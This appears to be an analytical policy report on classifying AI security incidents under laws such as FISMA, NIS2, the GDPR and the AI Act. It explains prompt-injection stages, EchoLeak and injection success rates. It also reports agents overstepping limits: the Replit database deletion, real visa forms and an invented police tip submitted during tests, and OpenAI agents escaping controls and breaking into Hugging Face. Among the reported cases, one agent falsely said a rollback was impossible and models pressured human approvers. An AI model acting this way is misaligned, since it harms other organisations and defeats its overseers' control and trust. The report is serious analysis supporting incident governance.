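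| Instruction obeyed | The model requests an email with the price list attached | Compromise | An incident under FISMA and probably under NIS2 | Still a hazard; outside the AI Act |
| Action taken | The email function sends the list | Compromise and security incident | An incident under both | Arguably an OECD incident, if losing a trade secret violates intellectual-property rights; probably outside the AI Act |
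| Harm done | A rival uses the list to take a contract from Harrow | Incident with harm | Already an incident | An OECD incident; a serious incident under the AI Act only if the harm to property is serious |

A compromise-based definition should normally begin to apply when the model obeys a hostile instruction, not when it reads one. An assistant that reads email has to read hostile email too, so the operator has lost nothing when the text enters the model's input. Someone applying FISMA could reply that the danger was already imminent, because only the model's training protected the price list from the hidden line. That argument is reasonable if the model often obeys such instructions, but weak if it almost never does. The same email would then be an incident at one company and not at another, depending on which model each used, and neither company could classify it without first estimating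 how often its model obeys injected instructions.

Once the model requests the outgoing email, it is following instructions in the supplier's text. The operator has lost authority over the system's instructions, at least for that run, even if ordinary code then refuses to send the file outside the company. It seems better to record this as a compromise that the permission check contained, because the next planted instruction may ask for something the check allows, and the operator now knows that the model will pass it on. One could object that the system as a whole was not compromised, since the model and the permission check belong to one product and nothing left it. This objection has some support under NIS2, where it is debatable whether a blocked request compromises the integrity of a service.

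Harm-based definitions are harder to apply to the later stages. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) under which an AI harm needs four elements: somebody who experienced the harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link to that system's behaviour. When somebody takes the price list, it is hard to name a harm beyond the loss of secrecy. The harm is clear once the rival wins the contract, but the direct link may be missing because the rival could have guessed the prices. Harrow might never establish all four elements, even though its security team has known for months that somebody took the file.

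Krawczyk and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database also counts near harm as an incident and files merely potential harm separately as an "issue". The hidden line in an unread email would be an issue, while the blocked request could be an incident because it came close to causing harm.

The GDPR would cover the example only if the hidden line had been a request for personal data, such as customers' addresses. The breach would then begin when the email was sent.

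An assistant's reply can itself be the action, without a tool call, as when planted text makes the assistant give customers a fraudster's telephone number. The stages can also be weeks apart, for instance when an assistant saves the planted text to its memory and acts on it later. If an agent sends a price list to the wrong address with no attacker involved, there was no injection.

### EchoLeak: a severe vulnerability without an incident

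EchoLeak is a flaw that security researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and files. According to a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it was fixed by June. In this kind of attack, text from an outsider leads the assistant to collect private data and put it into a web address that carries it to the attacker. Willison expects such leaks wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

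The flaw's official entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, describes it as AI command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". An attacker could exploit it remotely and without much difficulty, with no account and no action by the victim. Analysts at NIST's vulnerability database scored it at 7.5, or "high", because they saw no effect on integrity or on systems beyond the vulnerable one.

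Neither score measures whether anyone used the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added that information to the entry a few days after publication, in a field that reads "Exploitation: none" next to a technical impact of "total". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft likewise said nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild and customers didn't need to do anything.

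Like the warehouse's default password, EchoLeak was a weakness, however severe. It meets neither the GDPR's definition of a breach nor NIS2's definition of an incident, because both require something to have happened to actual data or services. The OECD might call it a hazard, since it could plausibly have led to a violation of people's rights. Only the broadest reading of FISMA might make it an incident, on the theory that a critical flaw in a widely used service puts information in imminent danger. But that reading would make every severe unpatched flaw an incident, and the term would no longer distinguish flaws from actual break-ins.

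"No known exploitation" describes only the evidence so far, though, and that can change. If Microsoft discovered next year that an outsider had used EchoLeak to take one company's files in March 2025, the company's incident would date from March 2025. The vulnerability's entry would need a new exploitation status, but the flaw and its severity would not change.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems. It marks a record as "realised" only if a real party suffered a real consequence. It codes EchoLeak as demonstrated because nobody has documented harm to a customer, even though an academic paper on it has "real-world" exploit in its title. Only five of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or from researchers reporting flaws to vendors involved realised harm,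 compared with 92 of the 110 records of attacks or attempts seen in the wild. The paper stresses that these counts reflect what people choose to publish, so they can't show how often agents fail.

One of the five cases, from 2026, contrasts with EchoLeak. Somebody used an exposed release token, a credential for publishing new versions of a software package, to publish a version that the package's owner had not authorised. Kumar and colleagues classify it as a case in which the agent acted and a real party suffered the consequence. The paper's summary includes the loss but not how the agent came to expose the token. If an outsider's text led the agent to reveal it, the case went through all five stages and was a prompt-injection incident. If the agent revealed it through an ordinary mistake, the unauthorised release was still a security incident, but not a prompt-injection incident.

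Another of the five began as a research demonstration but ended with attacker-controlled code running on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Kumar and colleagues count it as realised harm, which seems right because the researcher's good intentions did not change what ran on those machines. It would have remained a demonstration if the researcher had tested only on their own accounts.

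The public record still contains few clear cases of loss from prompt injection. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the academic literature on the security of AI and AI agents is extensive, while documented operational incidents are relatively few. Some cases may go unnoticed. The Harrow employee, for example, would have received a good summary of the week's email while the price list went out.

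### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection, and these vary enormously with the test. The figures below for Claude Fable 5.1 come from the September 2026 system card. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Design | Success without probes | Success with probes |
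|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions | 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios broken | 2.05% of attempts; 18 scenarios broken |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | The same 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios broken | 12.80% of attempts; 36 scenarios broken |
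| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts at each | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios broken | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios broken |
| Web browsing | 110 test environments, 10 attempts at each | 2.64% of attempts; 10 environments broken | None, with a second safeguard that also checks the agent's actions |

The largest difference is whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. Gray Swan selected its 1,804 attacks because they worked across several models, then ran them unchanged. For the coding tests, it trained an automated attacker on the same scenarios used in the tests. Anthropic calls this set-up deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. The coding figures are therefore stress-test results, not estimates of the share of hostile emails that would succeed in everyday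 use. The Gray Swan benchmark can understate the risk, because a model can resist every known attack and still fail against a new one.

The model's name can also mislead, because Anthropic's safety classifiers divert some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier coding attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid answer. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and none of those attacks succeeded. The rates in the table describe the product that customers use, and most of the weakness in the coding tests came from the older model.

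A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. According to The Decoder, attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark when the model came out. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, but by then Anthropic's reporting covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and its results included the diverted requests. Other developers' models did worse on the September version. The success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most.

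Outside researchers have also criticised how developers present such results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* covers a report arguing that Anthropic disclosed weaker blocking of prompt injections in those earlier models, but only quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The report also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

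These rates don't cover the early stages of the five, because Anthropic chose its browsing environments so that the model always encounters the planted text. A program then checks whether the injection worked. The rates therefore estimate how often text that the model has read leads to the outcome the attacker wanted. They leave out emails that a spam filter deletes, and they don't measure how much damage a successful attack would do.

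### Why attempts make a poor threshold

Even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high chance of compromise. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1% success rate, that chance is just over 50% after 69 attempts and about 87% after 200.

Real attempts are not independent, as the results in the September card show. With probes on, the earlier coding attacker succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1. If every attempt in every scenario had had that same independent chance, 200 attempts would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. They broke only 18, because the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios and the other 22 withstood every attempt. An earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, had the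 same pattern. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 78.6% after eight.

The 87% is therefore probably too high for an average system facing repeated variations of one attack. This should only slightly reassure operators, because an attacker can spread attempts over many systems and needs only one weak one. The expected number of successes also doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. An attack with a 1% chance of success against each of a thousand inboxes will compromise ten on average, whether the compromised inboxes are scattered or all in one badly configured company.

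Attempts are a poor threshold for an incident. If 1% of attempts succeed, counting every attempt would produce about a hundred reports for every compromise. The number of reports would also rise whenever attackers sent more emails, even if the assistant had become no weaker. Counting only the cases in which the model obeys the injected instructions would at least give some information about the operator's own system.

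The same arithmetic is a reason to keep counting attempts. If an operator knows roughly how often its assistant follows planted instructions and sees attempts rise from 10 a month to 200, it can expect a compromise and should restrict the assistant's permissions before one happens.

Opening an incident only when a model obeys planted text creates two difficulties. Investigators have to infer obedience by comparing the text with what the model did next, which is harder than counting emails that a filter has already flagged. An operator that reports only what it finds also has a reason not to look very hard. A workable middle course would be to count all detected attempts, check every case in which planted text reached the model and the model then took an unusual action, and open an incident when the action matches the text. An operator would still miss some compromises, but fewer than if its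 staff were writing up every hostile email.

### When a trusted user vouches for a hostile document

The distinction between reading instructions and obeying them is less helpful when the user has told the agent to obey. Suppose a Harrow employee receives a set-up guide from a new supplier and tells the assistant to follow the steps in it. Most of the steps are ordinary, but one is to upload the wholesale price list to the supplier's website "for matching", and the supplier turns out to be a fraud.

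The employee has authority to direct the assistant, and she told it to follow the guide, so it is hard to say that the model confused data with instructions. If she had followed the guide by hand, she might have uploaded the file herself, and most people would call that fraud or phishing. On this view, the attacker deceived the employee, and the assistant only carried out her request.

The opposite view is that authority to follow a guide has limits. A person who asks a colleague to set up a supplier's account by following a guide has agreed only to the steps such a guide would normally contain, not to whatever a stranger chose to write in it. She could not reasonably have meant to include uploading a confidential price list, and the attacker relied on the assistant not noticing this.

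The classification should depend heavily on whether the employee could see the step. If it was in hidden text, she can't have authorised it, and the case is an ordinary indirect injection, even if her request was careless. If it was in plain view and she read it, the fraud deceived her. The common case is harder, because the step was visible on page nine but she never read that far. It seems best to treat this as an injection when the step goes beyond the purpose of her request, because the text then made the assistant do something she hadn't asked for. Reasonable investigators will sometimes disagree about what a request covered.

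The disagreement matters more for identifying the cause than for deciding whether an incident occurred. An outsider obtained the price list by deception, so confidentiality was lost and the event would be an incident under NIS2 on either view. It very probably would be under FISMA too, since permission obtained by fraud is a weak basis for claiming lawful authority. Under a harm-based definition, the answer still depends on what the fraudster does with the list.

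The cause does matter for the repair. If the employee was deceived, Harrow needs better checks on new suppliers. If the assistant exceeded her request, the vendor needs to change how it handles instructions in documents. A filter that looks for instructions in incoming text is little help, because the employee asked for a document full of them. A check on outgoing actions is more promising, such as asking her to confirm before a confidential file leaves the company. Improving the model may not be enough. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards) is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify. A competent fraudster will include such claims in the guide.

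## When an agent misuses tools it was allowed to use

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody has planted text for it to read. Kumar and colleagues list 92 public records of failures with no adversary, and in 87 of them somebody suffered a real consequence. An investigator of such a case will find no intruder or hostile document, only logs of the agent using a permitted tool and a valid credential to do something nobody wanted.

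### How a tool call is proposed, authorised and executed

Before a conversation starts, the software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes, such as the order number and amount for a refund. The model proposes a call by writing structured text that names the tool and fills in the arguments. Writing this text does not run the tool.

The proposal then goes to the scaffolding, the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), this code may check whether a request has the right structure and whether a tool is safe to use. The scaffolding, or the service behind the tool, also allows or blocks the call. This can depend on a fixed rule such as the £50 refund limit, a person who clicks "approve", or a second AI system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment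 and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts by models to escape a test environment. If it detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

If the call goes ahead, the code sends it to a database, payment system or website, usually with a credential, though a public web form needs none. The credential may be the user's own, which gives the agent that person's rights, or it may belong to an account that exists only for the agent. The receiving system can identify who is acting only by the credential, so if the assistant deletes orders through an employee's account, the database log will name the employee. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to track delegation, meaning who passed authority to whom, so that investigators can find where a failure began.

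Authorisation checks are usually narrow. The refund code can check that this account may pay £35 against this order, but not whether this is the order the customer wrote about or whether she wanted a refund at all.

### Five kinds of misuse

The Harrow assistant could pass every check and still go wrong in several ways:

- **Wrong tool.** A customer asks for no more marketing emails, and the assistant calls the function that deletes her account.
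- **Wrong arguments.** It refunds £35 for a sieve that cost £3.50.
- **Wrong order.** It deletes the old product list before confirming that the new one has loaded.
- **Wrong target.** It runs a clean-up on the live database instead of the test copy.
- **Beyond the request.** An employee asks why a refund failed, and the assistant issues another one.

These overlap in practice, since an agent that cleans up the wrong database has also done something its user didn't ask for. Calls made in the wrong order are the easiest mistakes to overlook, because each call may be correct by itself. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend describing an agent incident as a trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that led to it.

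According to Ezell and colleagues, the causes include unclear requests, tools that don't respond, and agents with more access than their task needs. In one of their examples, a user let an agent run commands on his computer over SSH, and its changes left the computer unusable. An attacker could also exploit unneeded access, so removing it helps prevent both accidents and attacks.

### Why breach definitions miss much of this

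Security law covers some of the destruction agents cause. NIS2 would cover an agent's deletion of a company's database, while FISMA might not if the agent's credentials were valid. Even when the lost data is personal, the GDPR treats the loss as a personal-data breach only if it results from a breach of security, and it is debatable whether an agent breaches security by doing what its credentials allow.

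False records are harder to classify as security incidents. A police tip form is meant to accept text from strangers. If an agent submits an invented tip, the site still stores it accurately and keeps it available to the right people. If "integrity" were extended to cover false content, every lie typed into a web form would count as a security incident.

Officials faced this problem in October 2026, after an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications through a public form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a State Department official said nobody had compromised or hacked the department's systems. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, nevertheless described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". It said AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving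 their models, but its statement didn't define an incident or set a penalty for failing to disclose one.

### Permission, purpose and reversibility

Three tests could identify misuse without requiring a break-in.

The permission test is whether the agent did something it was not allowed to do. "Allowed" can refer to what the agent's credentials make possible or to what somebody with authority has said. A test based only on credentials can't detect the misuse of a permitted tool, so the test also has to cover spoken and written instructions. It also has to specify whose permission matters, because a user can authorise an agent to fill in forms but not to file false information with somebody else.

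Under the purpose test, an event counts if the agent's action went beyond what the user was trying to achieve. This covers actions nobody thought to forbid. It also requires judging what the user wanted, which may be hard to establish from a two-line request.

An investigator applying the reversibility test checks whether the agent caused an effect that can't be undone. The investigator can judge this by whether the damage turned out to be permanent, or by whether the agent's operator could count on undoing the action at the time. Under the second version, a payment to a stranger counts as irreversible even if the stranger sends the money back.

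### The Replit deletion

On Replit, people build software by describing what they want to a coding agent. According to Kumar and colleagues, in July 2025 the agent reportedly deleted a production database, the one a live application relies on. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software, and after repeated instructions to leave things alone. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, posted that month that the agent had reported that a rollback was impossible, but that a rollback then worked.

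The deletion succeeded, so the agent's credentials must have permitted it, but its instructions plainly prohibited it. The freeze seems to have been an instruction without technical enforcement, like a refund limit that exists only in the system prompt.

The purpose test gives the same answer with less argument, because a user who repeatedly told the agent to change nothing can't have wanted it to delete his database.

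Reversibility is less clear. The rollback succeeded, so the outcome was not permanent, but the action itself seemed irreversible to the customer, partly because the agent's own report was wrong. Kumar and colleagues classify the case as real data loss, which is reasonable because the customer was without his data until the rollback.

The outcome version would also treat identical behaviour differently. If an agent deleted two customers' databases and only one customer had a working backup, only the other customer's deletion would count as an incident. A backup should lower an event's severity grade, but the event should still be recorded.

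### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions its Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal use. It sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get round the limits of a tool that fetches web pages. The first is unauthorised entry, while the other three are closer to misuse of ordinary tools.

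Anthropic found most of the cases by reading old transcripts, in a review that began in July. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts or the share of runs affected. The cases therefore show that such behaviour happens, but not how often.

#### The visa applications

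*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in all. Curi and colleagues report that all were for non-immigrant visas, one from May and 19 from August, and that the department processed none of them.

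Anyone can open the public form, so the model didn't have to bypass any access controls. But it had permission to use only the practice copy. It may also have broken an instruction to stop before submitting. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that a model had submitted forms to an unnamed government site instead of stopping before submission. These could well be the same forms.

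The applications also went beyond the purpose of the task, since a practice form exists so that nobody has to send a real one. Their outcome was reversible because the department could discard them, but Anthropic could not have counted on the department to do so when the model pressed "submit".

Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in its report "persistence", meaning that when the model can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The visa case fits that description well. A person would probably have told somebody that the practice form wouldn't load.

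#### The false tip

The police case began with a much vaguer task, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July, one run of Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

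The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. Read literally, they gave the model permission, unless a false murder tip counts as "destructive". But the police had not agreed to receive invented tips, so the model lacked permission if the test also requires the website owner's consent.

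Even the purpose test needs some interpretation here. The model was asked to perform example tasks, and in a sense it performed one. Anthropic thinks it was probably producing sample content, not trying to mislead anyone. But the people who banned purchases and destructive submissions evidently wanted harmless examples, and inventing evidence about a murder is not harmless. The tip exceeded their purpose even though they hadn't written a rule against it.

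The effect was small because the tip site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. If a detective had followed it up, the time spent could not have been recovered, and suspicion might have fallen on someone who happened to live nearby.

#### What the tests conclude

| Test | Replit deletion | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, judged by credentials | Not exceeded | Not exceeded; the form was public | Not exceeded; the form was public |
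| Permission, judged by instructions | Exceeded | Exceeded | Doubtful; no rule against forms |
| Purpose | Exceeded | Exceeded | Exceeded, though the task was vague |
| Reversibility, judged by outcome | Undone by a rollback | No lasting effect | No lasting effect |
| Reversibility, judged by action | Irreversible as far as the user knew | Irreversible without the department's help | Irreversible without the police's help |

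The purpose test and the action version of the reversibility test both identify all three events. Purpose seems the better starting point. Reversibility would be a poor threshold by itself because agents properly do many irreversible things, such as sending an email the user dictated.

The main objection to this test is that it covers too much. An agent that formats a table badly has also departed from what its user wanted, but that doesn't need an incident report. The test could be limited to actions that change something important outside the agent's own workspace, such as live data, money or another organisation's records. This would exclude the badly formatted table and still include all three cases. A company could also try to escape the test by describing its purpose very broadly after the event, so investigators should rely on the original request and any restrictions that came with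 it.

Official US guidance takes a different approach. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an adversary directed the agent, for instance through prompt injection, because the agent itself must be the source of the problem.

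Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, and that seems right, because the model left the practice environment. The police tip is harder to classify, because the model had instructions to perform tasks on live pages and it is not obvious which control it compromised. The definition might therefore exclude the tip, which drew a public rebuke from a police department. The guidance's separate category for near misses may not cover it either, because it requires a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

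The three events also differ under a harm-based definition. The Replit deletion arguably harmed property, which would make it an OECD incident. The visa applications and the tip probably harmed nobody, so they were at most hazards. Anthropic similarly describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. Bot Mutiny reports that the Philadelphia police found no sign of a breach, but thought it no less serious that an AI system had presented invented information as a witness's account. Both judgements can be correct, since Anthropic was describing the result and the police were describing the act.

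### Designed and effective autonomy

An agent's designed autonomy is what its operator intends it to do without asking, while its effective autonomy is what it can actually do before a person can intervene. Pustozerova and colleagues make a similar distinction in listing both actual and potential levels of autonomy as things an incident report might record.

An agent's designed autonomy often differs from its effective autonomy because operators describe the first in words, while credentials, network connections and staff attention determine the second. During the code freeze, the Replit agent was not supposed to change anything, but it was able to delete the whole database. The visa model was supposed to use only the practice form, but it could reach the live internet. It submitted an application in May and 19 more in August, and Anthropic discovered the activity only in late September.

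In the police case, by contrast, the design itself was too permissive. Anthropic had chosen to let the model act on random live websites without a person checking each step, so the model's effective autonomy was fairly close to its designed autonomy. Nobody at the company noticed the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police learned of it in the second week of October.

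These findings require different fixes. If effective autonomy exceeds the design, engineers need to enforce the existing limits in code, for example by withdrawing the agent's write access to the database during a freeze. If the design itself allowed too much, stricter enforcement won't help, and the operator has to narrow the task. Anthropic did something close to this when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has also built tooling that blocked every case in the report in testing. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because the engineers already knew what those cases looked like.

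In the registry that Kumar and colleagues maintain, real harm occurred in 54% of the relevant records about fully autonomous systems and only 8% of those about systems that need human approval. This difference is weak evidence that approval prevents harm, because almost all the records in the second group came from researchers who were demonstrating or reporting flaws.

### What an "approve" click proves

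Suppose a Harrow employee asks the assistant to remove duplicate orders. She clicks "approve" on a box that reads "Run clean-up?", and the assistant deletes 2,000 genuine orders. Harrow's software vendor might argue that the assistant did nothing wrong because a human authorised the deletion.

The click authorised only what she could reasonably have understood from the box. If the box had named the live database, given the number of orders and let her inspect them, the vendor would have a good argument. The deletion would have been within the agent's permission, and her decision would have been the main cause, although the assistant's bad proposal would have contributed. But the box showed only "Run clean-up?", so she approved the removal of duplicates. Deleting genuine orders went beyond both the permission she gave and her purpose, just as it would have without the click.

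Some products also offer an "always allow" button. A person who clicks it approves a whole class of actions at once and may never see the later ones. The operator might describe the agent as supervised, but it is in effect fully autonomous for that class of actions.

It seems best to classify the event by its effect and by the original request, and to treat the approval as evidence about its cause. One could object that discounting an approval afterwards excuses people too easily, because it gives reviewers less reason to read what they approve and means a vendor can never rely on a customer's consent. That objection has some force when deciding who should pay for the loss, but much less when deciding whether an incident occurred, because the 2,000 orders are gone whoever was at fault.

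That evidence can be weak, because an approver may lack the time or knowledge to judge a request, and the agent may influence the decision. KRDO reported that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models with lowered safeguards pressured a human approver while carrying out an unsanctioned task. A log entry that reads "approved by user" doesn't show any of this. Investigators need the exact wording the approver saw, any messages the agent sent beforehand, the time between the request and the click, and the number of requests the same person handled that day. If the Harrow employee had approved 200 requests that morning, each within two seconds, she probably hadn't read the one about the clean-up.

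## When an AI agent breaks into other organisations' systems

During 2026, AI agents also got into systems that, unlike a visa form or a police tip page, were closed to outsiders. No human had told the agents to attack these systems. The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out some of the safeguards found in the customer versions. It gave the agents no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the restrictions, took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure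 and searched other companies' systems for answers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

OpenAI partly blames tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found ways to exchange messages. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer, which they could work out from material online. But some kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

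On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet, and by the next day agents were running code on the company's servers. They eventually ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained "limited private data" and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators.

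It is less clear whether the agents reached personal data. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners, and OpenAI didn't specify in its August account whose private data the agents obtained. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. Its automated monitoring flagged the activity, and the company stopped it and told the public and law enforcement without knowing whose model was responsible. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests, so the investigators used an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI detected unusual activity inside its own network on 19 July. The next day, its staff connected this with Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July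 and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack.

OpenAI could have found out much sooner. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June also led responders to the messages, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI opened a security incident, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

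Disclosure came two days after the July alert, but about eight weeks after the first observation by OpenAI's staff. A legal deadline that runs from "discovery" could start at either point.

### Other break-ins in 2026

OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software for the Ruby programming language. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that EU officials acknowledged in September that OpenAI had failed to report this, although the AI Act required it to.

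Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

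Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test at an outside laboratory. According to Soares, Google said that the model had found information online and guessed credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Anthropic has published a report on similar incidents during its own cybersecurity evaluations. In early September, MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

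Fischer and Presta say that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, though they don't break this down by case. A statistics portal normally publishes totals, not patients' records, but that is only weak evidence that an intruder couldn't reach those records through it. If they are right, a data-protection authority would have had no reason to hear about most of these break-ins.

### How the definitions apply

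The July intrusion was a compromise at two companies. Hugging Face lost authority over some of its servers and data, and OpenAI lost authority over its agents and part of its own network. The main definitions apply to what happened at Hugging Face as follows:

| Definition | Does the intrusion fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, personal-data breach | Only if the agents reached personal data | Hugging Face had not settled this when it disclosed the intrusion |
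| FISMA | Yes, on its wording | The agents had no lawful authority, and they jeopardised confidential data |
| NIS2 | Yes, on its wording | The agents compromised the confidentiality of data and the integrity of servers |
| OECD, AI incident | Probably | The damage to servers is arguably harm to property |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Nobody was injured, and evidence of deception is doubtful |
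| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Probably not | They use the same definition, and neither was in force |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Disputed | The harm may not be on the Act's list, and the research exemption may apply |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, on the more natural reading | A serious cybersecurity breach needs no injury |

Criminal law fits these cases poorly because it generally requires a person who meant to break in. Fischer and Presta point out that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to establish when an AI system acts by itself. Civil claims can run into a similar difficulty. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether that argument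 should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

### Why California did not require a report

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the intrusion injured nobody. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore concentrates on the fourth. An event qualifies under it only if a model deceives its developer, the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and the catastrophic risk is materially higher.

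The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. This might be deception, or they might have used every means available without hiding anything. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders had little evidence either way. OpenAI's August account describes forbidden message channels and evaded controls. That is closer to getting around restrictions than to lying, so it still looks doubtful that the incident meets the deception requirement.

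The evaluation exception probably doesn't apply. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena see no sign that OpenAI designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

They think the risk requirement is the hardest to meet, because the intrusion caused limited financial harm and came nowhere near killing dozens of people. OpenAI later weakened that argument somewhat by calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying that its models' capabilities now made loss-of-control incidents possible. A regulator could reasonably treat this as evidence of increased risk, but the event would still fall outside the law unless it also involved deception.

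California reached the same result. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the reporting threshold met. The governor had vetoed an earlier, broader bill by the law's author, Scott Wiener, who called the narrower coverage a mistake.

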